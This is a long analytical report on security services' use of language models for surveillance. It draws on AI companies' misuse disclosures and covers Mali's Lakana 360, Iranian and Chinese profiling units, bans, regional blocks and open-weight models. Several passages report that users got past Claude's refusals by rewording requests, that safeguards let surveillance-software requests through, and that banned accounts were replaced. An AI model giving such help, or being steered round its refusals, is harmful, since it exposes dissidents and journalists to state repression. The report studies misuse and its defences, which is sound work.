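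After the ACLU showed the companies its findings, Facebook and Instagram cut off this access. Twitter suspended Geofeedia on 11 October 2016, the day the findings became public, as Engadget's *ACLU* (2016) reported. The companies could limit Geofeedia without changing its software, because a monitoring tool loses much of its value without a steady supply of posts. The same would be true of a language model used for monitoring.

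But the platforms were slow to act. In a letter the day before, Ozer, Bibring and colleagues (2016) pointed out that Twitter's rules already banned developers from knowingly helping others to track its users. Twitter didn't enforce that rule against Geofeedia until outsiders obtained the records. Facebook stressed that Geofeedia had seen only public posts. Those posts stayed public, so a police officer could still read them in a browser or try to scrape them. Lermen and colleagues recommend limits on automated access and bulk downloads, which would slow scraping.

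A platform has no such power over a phone in a police station or a telephone network that the state controls. In Pakistan, for example, Geedge's equipment collects data directly from the network, which doesn't require any website's permission.

Language models also weaken the restriction in a way that Geofeedia's software could not, because AI companies have already collected some of the data to train them. A platform that closes its data feeds today can't remove old posts from a model already trained on them. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Reddit users without access to Reddit, and three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people in Wen and Li's study without searching the web.

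Models can also collect new information by talking to people. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out its users' location, age and sex. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed these details correctly 59% of the time, although the simulated users had been told not to reveal them. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so real people might be more or less careful. Ball imagines the FBI using similar AI personas to join the private Signal and Telegram groups where protesters organise. An informer inside a group can read its messages despite the encryption, and a security service could run far more AI informers than human ones.

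## How have security services used language models so far?

Security services and their contractors have used language models to write surveillance software, pick out opponents from social media posts, draft daily reports and coach an operative through conversations with possible informants. Most of the public evidence comes from two American companies that publish accounts of users they have banned. The fullest account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes surveillance operations that used the company's Claude models between January and July 2026. OpenAI has published a smaller number of cases since February 2025.

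The companies can read what a user typed, but they usually have to infer who the user worked for and what happened next. The table gives their conclusions. The first seven cases come from Anthropic and the last four from OpenAI.

| Operation | Who was behind it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360, phone interception in Mali | Probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service | Installed on the customer's own machines |
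| Two Iranian units using the "Arman" case files | Units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies (high confidence) | In use |
| S2T's social media profiling | S2T, a surveillance company, or someone acting for it | Pilot |
| Chinese religious-affairs desk | Users believed to be aligned with the Chinese government | Daily reports |
| Chinese police and state security briefings | Users believed to be from a city's cyber police, a police academy and a state security bureau | Daily reports by the police and the bureau |
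| Chinese public opinion briefings | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) | Daily reports |
| Recruitment aimed at Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Conversations with targets |
| "Peer Review" | Users probably in China who claimed to supply its security services | Sales material and code; use unknown |
| Social media "probe" and Uyghur travel warnings | Individuals apparently linked to Chinese government bodies | Proposals |
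| "Cyber special operations" | A person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Reports on operations, some of which matched real online activity |
| System for watching "key persons" | Users probably in China; employer unknown | A general outline |

All of these cases are repurposing, because Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose products. But several users were building systems intended for surveillance from the start, which has no close parallel in the history of filtering. SmartFilter was a finished product that governments bought to block websites. Governments can similarly use a language model directly to read posts, but they can also use it to write a surveillance system that then runs without the model.

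### Writing the software

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model for most of the engineering of a national interception platform called Lakana 360. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile networks, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM card, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, and infer when people are meeting in secret. It also matches people against the national biometric register.

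An intelligence officer can enter any phone number into the platform and get a written dossier on its user. Claude helped design and build the platform, but other language models, running on the customer's own machines, write the dossiers. The platform therefore kept working after Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude.

Malian law requires a court order before anyone can disclose some of these records. According to Anthropic, the user had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the software that writes dossiers. The check is now off by default, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely.

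Some of these features resemble those that Pakistan got from Geedge, a company with its own products, staff and foreign contracts. Mali's intelligence service seems to have needed only one consultant and an AI subscription. The consultant still needed access to the phone networks, which no language model could supply, so AI made the programming easier but not the data collection.

In the Iranian case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units. Both units fed information into Arman, a central system of case files. Each file had space for a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action".

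One unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude as its engineering department. Its main product was an extension for the Firefox browser that looked like a guide to prayer times but harvested the identities of social media users. The unit also built:

- a tool for unmasking the users of a messaging app
- a tool for finding the person behind a phone number
- a fake web page that collected national identity numbers
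- a bot that filed mass complaints against Telegram accounts.

Anthropic found that other operators used the unit's tools to monitor and profile Iranians. This case is therefore stronger than Mali's, where the evidence shows only installation.

The other unit had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It gave Claude the source code of Arman's underlying system and had it build a web interface. The two units shared no code or staff, but both used Claude to work on the same technical and usability problems with Arman. The larger unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though it isn't clear how many of those profiles involved Claude.

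Two more Iranian users wrote surveillance software with Claude. One designed parts of a platform that combined number-plate recognition with equipment that intercepts mobile phone identifiers. The same user wrote software to analyse the 244 members of a private Telegram group, using messages exported that day.

The other user built spyware that recorded what people typed into Telegram, along with web pages to deliver it. Some of these pages were disguised as sources of tools for getting around censorship, so the spyware was most likely to reach people trying to get past Iran's filters. Anthropic identified this user as Iranian but did not tie them to a security service, and it saw them use Claude only to build and test the spyware, not to run live operations.

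### Picking out opponents

The larger Iranian unit also used Claude to run a network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

People could have read this many posts without a model. One analyst would need about 54 working days at 2,880 posts a day, the quick pace assumed in the earlier cost comparison. The small OpenAI model in that comparison could classify the same number of posts for about $38. A security service could spare one analyst to do the job once, but with a model it could repeat the exercise every week. Anthropic doesn't report whether the 39 accounts were well chosen or what happened to their owners.

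S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company, sells surveillance to governments. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to the company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, mostly about Iran and the Persian Gulf. For each author, Claude returned a location, a political leaning and one of six social groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural. It attached a confidence rating to each answer.

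The platform then turned the results into briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government reports. These included sentiment scores for each Gulf nationality and suggestions for messages to counter what people were saying. The language and format suggest that the customers were in the Gulf, though Anthropic could not name any.

S2T already made surveillance products, and in this case it was adding a general-purpose model, Claude, to one of them. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure that it had found in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure offered fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect the members' names and then try to break into their devices. Anthropic found that the user had prepared more than 255 fake accounts, but saw no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real people.

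The Chinese religious-affairs desk collected information about individuals. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Some were public figures, while others were private citizens, such as an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

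One operator gave Claude material in several languages and had it fill in a fixed Chinese template for each person. The template covered the person's activities relating to China, any scandals, and their *zhuashou*, or "grab handles". The United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that co-opts or pressures groups outside the party, uses this term for anything it can exploit as leverage. The desk also gathered birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

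Anthropic attributes the work to a group aligned with the Chinese government because the targets matched the priorities of China's religious-affairs bodies. One user also told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. If that's true, it's the best evidence so far that language models ease the labour shortage Morozov described. It's stronger than the TRS sales claim he cited, because Anthropic could see the work and had no product to sell to the police. But Anthropic doesn't say how many people worked in the unit before. The number of investigations is also weak evidence of their quality. Even 2,000 a month would mean about 90 every working day, too many for one office to check carefully.

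### Writing the daily report

Several Chinese users gave Claude more ordinary office work. One was a contractor who did public opinion monitoring (*yuqing*), the party-state's term for tracking and managing what people say online. The contractor told Claude to act as a senior analyst for the Chinese government. Each day, an automated process fed Claude 15 to 30 or more articles from foreign news organisations and social media.

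Claude scored each item for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official language. For example, it changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put "human rights violations" in scare quotes. It then produced briefings for officials on dissidents, labour and student activists, ethnic minorities and human rights groups. Some briefings included recommendations for action that only a state could take.

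Claude saved the contractor effort by translating and rewriting the articles and formatting the results. The contractor hardly needed a model to cope with the volume, since a person could read 30 articles in a morning. Claude also helped write the operating manual for the process.

A city cyber police unit connected Claude to its own systems. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract information from websites, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The accounts it followed included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which the dissident Li Ying runs from abroad and which collects protest footage and censored news from inside China.

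A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on overseas dissidents and organisations. The briefings treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and described major human rights organisations as hostile forces. The bureau also asked for practical details of events abroad, including the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. A security service could use those details to photograph or confront attendees, although Anthropic doesn't report that the bureau did so.

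The bureau then wrote up its method as a manual on using AI, including a prompt that told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual suggests that the bureau wanted the work to become routine rather than depend on one enthusiastic officer. We can't tell from it how many colleagues adopted the method.

In a related case, a police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for the police to "control". Claude refused at first but complied after the student reworded the request. It advised which people to stop from petitioning the authorities, which to summon for questioning and which to watch closely. Of Anthropic's cases, this one most directly links a model's output to a recommendation to act against named people in China. But Anthropic doesn't report that the police acted on the list, which could have been a student exercise.

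### An official and his status reports

In OpenAI's most revealing case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement also used ChatGPT for office work, asking it to polish regular reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and silence critics at home and abroad. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user also asked for help planning an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a report indicating that the operation had gone ahead anyway.

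The user therefore mainly used ChatGPT to edit reports. According to those reports, people ran the operation, with at least hundreds of staff across China, including 300 in the user's province. The staff managed thousands of fake accounts and had a list of more than 100 tactics, which included filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts, posting dissidents' personal details and pressuring their families.

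The reports also mentioned AI systems running on the authorities' own computers for monitoring, profiling and translation. One claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. The claim became known outside the police because an official wanted to improve the reports' writing, and OpenAI couldn't confirm it. If the claim is true, the police were carrying out surveillance with models whose use no supplier could monitor.

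At the religious-affairs desk, one office seems to have replaced several teams, but the police in this case still employed hundreds of people even though they had access to language models. This may be because running fake accounts and visiting dissidents' relatives takes more labour than reading posts.

### Helping an operative recruit informants

The operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria began with analysing people and moved on to contacting them. Its main targets were Uyghur fighters who had recently joined Syria's new army, in formations that China considers terrorist, so part of the operation was conventional espionage. But the same user also monitored Uyghur journalists in exile.

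Software separate from Claude extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then matched people's identities across platforms, mapped their contacts and looked for weaknesses, such as money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment with the cause. The user singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Threatening those relatives would require help from security services inside China.

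Claude next scored candidates by how approachable they seemed, and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic to people who might have access to the Uyghur formations. The user, who didn't speak Arabic, offered them money for information. Claude translated their replies and advised on what to say next. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and their likely effect on the reader. Finally, it formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects were for an intelligence officer who would take over the contact.

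This falls short of the AI informers that Ball imagined joining protesters' private groups. A person chose the targets and conducted the conversations, and Claude refused requests to conduct covert interrogations and to create large numbers of fake personas. But the model replaced the Arabic speaker, so a service that would once have needed to find and vet a linguist for each dialect could start such an operation with its existing staff.

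Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to inform. The user also planned to file mass complaints against journalists at the *Uyghur Post* and use bots against them, but the evidence doesn't show whether the user did either. Anthropic's low confidence is about the user's exact position. It thinks the user is more likely to be a contractor than a state security organ acting directly.

### Proposals and sales pitches

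Most of the surveillance cases OpenAI has reported involve documents about systems that may never have existed. This is easy to miss because a proposal for a tool that scans six social networks sounds much like a description of one already in use.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a case named "Peer Review", in which users who probably worked in China had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The pitches claimed that the tool found online calls to join protests over human rights in China and sent them to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI couldn't verify any of these claims, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate.

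Besides the advertising, there was code that appeared to be the tool itself, which one user asked ChatGPT to debug. The code most often named Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta, as the model that would read the posts. ChatGPT helped with the programming and Llama would do the surveillance, the same division of labour as in Mali. OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had put the code to use, but the group did use ChatGPT directly to translate screenshots, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

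The cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) contain even less evidence of a working system. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the police considered dangerous. Neither user ran the monitoring on ChatGPT.

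The travel system might not need a language model. China's Golden Shield databases were already producing this kind of travel alert in the 2000s. A user who asks a chatbot to write a proposal for such a system may be saving only a day of paperwork.

Other users tried to investigate people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI concluded that these were individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it.

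OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request. The users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish where they worked.

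It is plausible that surveillance with language models advanced quickly between 2025 and 2026, since programming agents improved a great deal in that time. But the contrast between the proposals OpenAI reported and the working systems Anthropic reported is not enough to establish a trend, because the two companies have different users and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases.

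### China's own systems

Chinese police don't need Claude or ChatGPT, neither of which is officially available in China. The best survey of what they use instead is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It draws mainly on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and announcements by the authorities. These sources are much stronger evidence of which institutions are involved than a supplier's guess about who is behind an anonymous account, but they give less detail about what the systems do in practice.

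In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a system that pools data from across the city, to help process that data. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year, mentioning predicting risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, wrote that their system could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics", using data from video cameras and other sensors.

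DeepSeek had released the model only in January 2025, so some of these announcements may describe installations that officers had barely used. Ryan and colleagues consider generative AI in these city systems to be at a fairly early stage. They think it is probably most useful for handling large amounts of data and helping the authorities respond quickly, whether to a traffic accident or to the start of a protest.

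Older systems did some of the work that could be mistakenly credited to language models. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's police system had identified a fugitive on the street by matching his appearance to a record, leading officers to an arrest within 17 minutes. Shanghai's "206 System", which helps prosecutors and judges decide whether to arrest a suspect, dates from 2019. Its developer, iFlyTek, now also supplies a language model called Spark, which 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using by October 2024.

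Prisons have adopted language models too. In March 2025 the prison authority in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. It aimed to predict their behaviour and manage them accordingly. The announcement doesn't mention political prisoners, but the database would very likely include jailed dissidents.

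Police who use DeepSeek and Qwen are repurposing general-purpose models, but the Chinese state is also paying for language models designed for surveillance. Ryan and colleagues found that it was developing, and in some cases testing, systems to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to the documents, the purpose is to better monitor and control text, audio and video in these languages.

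The state has to fund this work because DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough in these languages, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. This weakness supports the earlier doubt about how far tests in English apply to Uyghur. It also gave speakers of small languages some accidental protection, which the government is spending money to remove. The researchers say China also wants to use the technology on the same communities in countries along the Belt and Road, its network of overseas infrastructure projects.

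Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that China announced the launch of a Tibetan language model in November 2025. A Tibetan model could also serve schools or translators, so the launch alone isn't evidence of surveillance.

Censorship has changed more than policing has. The censors King and colleagues described in 2013 checked posts by hand. By 2025 AI systems were doing much of this work, scanning huge amounts of material and deleting banned posts within seconds. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still needed people to make political and cultural judgements.

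Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, built AI censorship platforms and now sell them to smaller firms that must obey the same censorship rules. Unlike the makers of Western filters, they designed these products for state-mandated censorship from the beginning.

China's leadership has encouraged this. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) quotes the China analyst Bill Bishop on a Politburo meeting about governing the internet. Bishop thought the party had treated AI mainly as an industry to regulate but now saw it as a "functional instrument of social control".

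### Russia, the Gulf and elsewhere

There is less public evidence about other countries, and much of it isn't about dissidents. Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets. The operators took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and copied their conversations in bulk. The same method would work on an exiled journalist, but Anthropic's report describes no such victim.

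The Russian cases that OpenAI published in August and October 2026 concern influence campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who promoted a fake think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers invented journalists and similar deceptions by Russian and Iranian users.

A case from the United Arab Emirates is closer to monitoring critics. A user whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to UAE officials ran an influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. For this campaign, the user had Claude help compile detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Other files covered independent UN human rights experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the files reached the officials they were written for.

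Intelligence agencies in democracies use AI too. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which concentrates on the United Kingdom, found that agencies appear to use it to analyze vast amounts of public and private data. They can probably also use it to map relationships and identify targets. They do this almost entirely in secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it involves language models or whether any of it concerns political activists. The list of Chinese cases is long partly because of which users the American companies looked for and caught.

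### Were any of the targets harmed?

No public case yet traces an arrest, an assault or a disappearance to a language model. In October 2026, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, three researchers connected with Citizen Lab, reviewed Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. Transnational repression is a government's effort to threaten, monitor or silence exiles and diaspora communities abroad. The researchers thought that this kind of monitoring could support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informers. According to a Chinese-language summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they acknowledged that Anthropic had not shown that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks.

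The best-documented harm to dissidents comes from the "cyber special operations", but that harm is hard to attribute to AI. The official claimed in reports that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI found real activity that matched several of these claims. For example, fake obituaries and gravestone pictures had circulated for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. X had restricted the account of another critic, Hui Bo, and searches for the name brought up impostors.

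The user also described operatives who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI couldn't check that story. None of these tactics requires a language model, and the false reports of Jie's death date from August 2023, well before the release of DeepSeek-R1.

Much of the campaign also failed. In one update, the official counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had more than 300 shares or comments. Hui Bo and Teacher Li were still posting at the end of November 2025.

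The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented security services in Mali detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Lakana 360 could help the services find such people, but no evidence connects it to a particular abduction. The Iranian tools come closest to being linked to action against individuals, because operators used them on real people and the resulting files had a place to record "action", but what the action was in any individual case is unknown.

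This kind of evidence may take years to appear. In the Libyan case against Amesys, the security services' own files came to light nine years after the company signed its contract, and only after the government that kept them had fallen. Most of the systems Anthropic reported were less than a year old at the time, and the governments using them are still in power.

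## Can a supplier cut off a language model as it could a filter?

Anthropic banned every account it connected to its 2026 surveillance cases, but Mali's interception platform kept working because its language models ran on the customer's own machines. A ban cuts off only what runs on the supplier's computers, and how much that is depends on the arrangement between supplier and customer.

| Arrangement | What the supplier sees | What it can withdraw | What keeps working |
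|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that needs updates | Some of the addresses that users request, and sometimes status messages from the device | Database updates, repairs and, if the licence expires, the software itself | The old categories, and every site the customer added |
| Hosted model | Every text the customer submits and every answer | The model, for one request, one account or a whole country | Software, reports and lists that the customer already has |
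| Open-weight model on local machines | Nothing after the download | Future versions | Everything |

In principle, a company that hosts a model has far more power to cut off a user than the filter makers had. Blue Coat said it had no way to switch off its devices in Syria, and Websense could cut off only the Yemeni subscriptions it had identified. The host of a model can see what a user is doing and stop it at once, and the user has no older copy to fall back on. But the user can replace a model more easily than a filter. Instructions in ordinary language will usually work on a competitor's model with few changes, whereas YemenNet had to install another company's filter.

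Choosing an open-weight model doesn't always free a customer from suppliers. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a company to run them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Like any other host, Fireworks could close a customer's account, but the customer could run the same model elsewhere.

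### Usage policies and regional blocks

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban covers analysis of old data as well as live monitoring. Customers also may not build or improve tools for such surveillance, pick out content for a government to censor, or unmask anonymous users to harass or surveil them. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer or slow, limit or end their access.

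Websense chose its customers by who they were, refusing to sell to anyone engaged in government censorship. Anthropic's policy mostly restricts what customers do, which is harder to police because one account may do many different things. The policy also makes exceptions for journalism, content moderation and aggregated or anonymised analysis, provided nobody uses them for a forbidden purpose. A sentiment score for each Gulf nationality, like those in S2T's briefings, might pass as aggregated analysis if the supplier saw nothing else. Anthropic may also agree different terms with some government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

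Regional blocks, such as those that keep Claude and ChatGPT out of China, are cruder. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's block to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic acknowledged that Chinese firms had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that some people in China also reach Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs.

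A supplier's regional block resembles the Great Firewall, except that it is imposed from outside the country. Roberts argued that the firewall works because most people won't put up with the friction of getting past it. A state security bureau will put up with much more friction than a student in Tehran who wants help with an essay, so a regional block may well keep out more ordinary users than police. Nobody has measured this, but the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report show that Chinese and Iranian security bodies gained access.

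The block still gives the supplier a reason to close an account without deciding what the work was for. When Anthropic banned the 16 accounts of the two Iranian units, it cited its regional rules as well as its ban on surveillance.

### Refusals and bans

A hosted model can also refuse a request, which a filter could not do when a censor entered the address of an opposition newspaper. The record of refusals is mixed. Claude turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the units still got their tools because, Anthropic says, its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian who built spyware for Telegram users, but the safeguards were less consistent over the rest of the project, and the user still ended up with the spyware.

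Claude's refusals didn't always hold, as with the police academy student's list. In another of the Chinese police and state security cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic says it is using these failures to develop new safeguards and train its models.

These cases can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and Claude gave at least some help in each. A police officer who gave up after one refusal would probably not appear among them, and neither would one whom Anthropic never noticed. The cases support the narrower conclusion that Claude was better at refusing when the purpose was plain from the request.

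Bans come even later. By the time Anthropic acted, the unit in Qom had finished its Firefox extension and other operators were using the unit's tools. Accounts are also easy to replace. The spyware developer used only free ones, and Anthropic found that the Chinese public opinion contractor had a second group of accounts, which it also banned. Anthropic says it now looks for the same patterns of behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many banned users came back or how many moved to another company's model.

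A ban hurts some users much more than others. The contractor's daily briefings would have stopped until the contractor found another model, while the Malian consultant lost access to the model for programming but kept the program it had already written.

### The same request from a newsroom and a police bureau

When a national telecom company orders a filter for all its subscribers and asks for the category "Political", the seller knows who the customer is and roughly what the product will do. Netsweeper would have been unlikely to mistake such an order for a school's. A language model's supplier can learn much less from the requests it sees. A local reporter or anyone planning to join the Vancouver march would want the same details of it as the Chinese state security bureau did.

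Programming work reveals even less. A web interface for a database of personal files could belong to a hospital or a housing charity, and a browser extension that displays prayer times is an ordinary product. Thousands of companies pay to have foreign news translated into Chinese and summarised.

The supplier therefore has to judge from context, such as the user's other requests and how the results will be presented. In many of Anthropic's cases, the users provided that context by describing an official role or asking for reports in a government format.

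A stricter supplier would catch more police officers, but it would also shut out many people with good reasons to ask. Suppose a million people use a model to follow news about protests, and 100 of them work for security services. Suppose the supplier's detector catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which would be very good for judging why people are using the model.

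- Security service users flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Other users flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

About 99 of every 100 flagged users would be innocent, and a fair number would probably be journalists, researchers and activists, since they follow protests more closely than most people. The figures are invented, but the problem exists whenever the users a supplier wants to catch are rare. The supplier can't safely ban everyone its software flags, so staff have to investigate, which limits how many cases they can handle. Websense had an easier job in Yemen, where it had to find a few large subscriptions among its customers.

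### When the customer is the supplier's own government

A dispute in the United States tested whether a supplier can hold its own government to such terms. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let Claude be used for mass spying on Americans or for killing without human involvement. A $200 million contract collapsed over this dispute, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

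A federal judge in San Francisco ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

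This customer therefore objected to the supplier's very power to refuse. It could also turn to another supplier. ABC News reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The disputed term covered domestic surveillance, so it would not by itself have protected a dissident in another country.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A government that doesn't want to depend on a supplier can use an open-weight model, and by late 2026 this meant giving up fairly little capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had achieved. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

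Other measures give similar or somewhat larger gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and concluded that either kind of model can handle tasks of under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to the average of about four months reported by the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

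A surveillance system may stay in use for years, so a lag of a few months doesn't matter much to its owner. On Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model of 3 December matched the best hosted models of about 1 September. All the surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted were earlier than that. Their users also worked with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines rather than the company's strongest models, partly because the more capable Fable 5 came out only in June.

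A consultant could therefore probably build another Lakana 360 in December 2026 with a model that nobody can take away. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming tasks that businesses were paying Anthropic for. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability, and a long engineering project is harder than most tests. But if their judgment is roughly right, refusing engineering help to a security service delays it by months.

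Sorting posts requires a less capable model than building software does, and Hilbig's laptop models did it almost as well as the best of the paid models. A hosted model may be more useful to police who want to identify an author from a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on that test.

The developers in "Peer Review" apparently thought a very small model would be enough. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that their code most often referred to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, run through Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own computer. This version is small enough to run on a good laptop. Small open-weight models have done badly on coded language in Chinese, so this one might have missed much of what a censor would want to find.

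OpenAI's ban stopped the group from using OpenAI's models for debugging but couldn't stop it from using Llama. OpenAI suggested that the operators of open-source models might have information about the tool's effects. But if the group ran Llama on its own machines, Meta would have received no data from it either.

A stricter licence would not have helped much either. Iranian internet providers used SmartFilter without any licence at all, and its maker at least had a database to withhold. A licence that forbade surveillance would also fail the usual definition of open source, which, as Mozilla sets out, rules out discrimination against any field of endeavour.

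### The case for open weights

The same independence benefits people who have reason to distrust suppliers. A human rights group could translate and search the testimony of torture victims on its own laptop, without sending any of it to a company that might be hacked or receive a court order. A dissident in Hong Kong could run a downloaded DeepSeek model without DeepSeek seeing the questions. This is a serious advantage. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it warned that the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data with intelligence services.

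A supplier that can monitor its language model for misuse can read an activist's requests as well as a police bureau's. The activist has to trust the supplier to use this power only against the police.

Mozilla gives examples of what people have done without a supplier's permission. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. These are not dissidents, but dissidents could use both approaches. A model that needs no signal also works during an internet shutdown, and exiled Uyghurs or Tibetans could build their own language tools instead of leaving that work to the Chinese state.

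States still have one advantage, because they hold the phone records, camera footage and identity databases that make a model dangerous, while an activist group usually has only its own files. But this no longer affects whether to restrict models that are already public, since nobody can recall the copies. A US ban, which the government considered and rejected in 2026, would not have bound the Chinese companies that publish many of the best models, so law-abiding activists would have lost access while Chinese police kept it. The harder decision is about future models, especially any that are good at things police can't yet do with existing ones.

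### The cute cat argument

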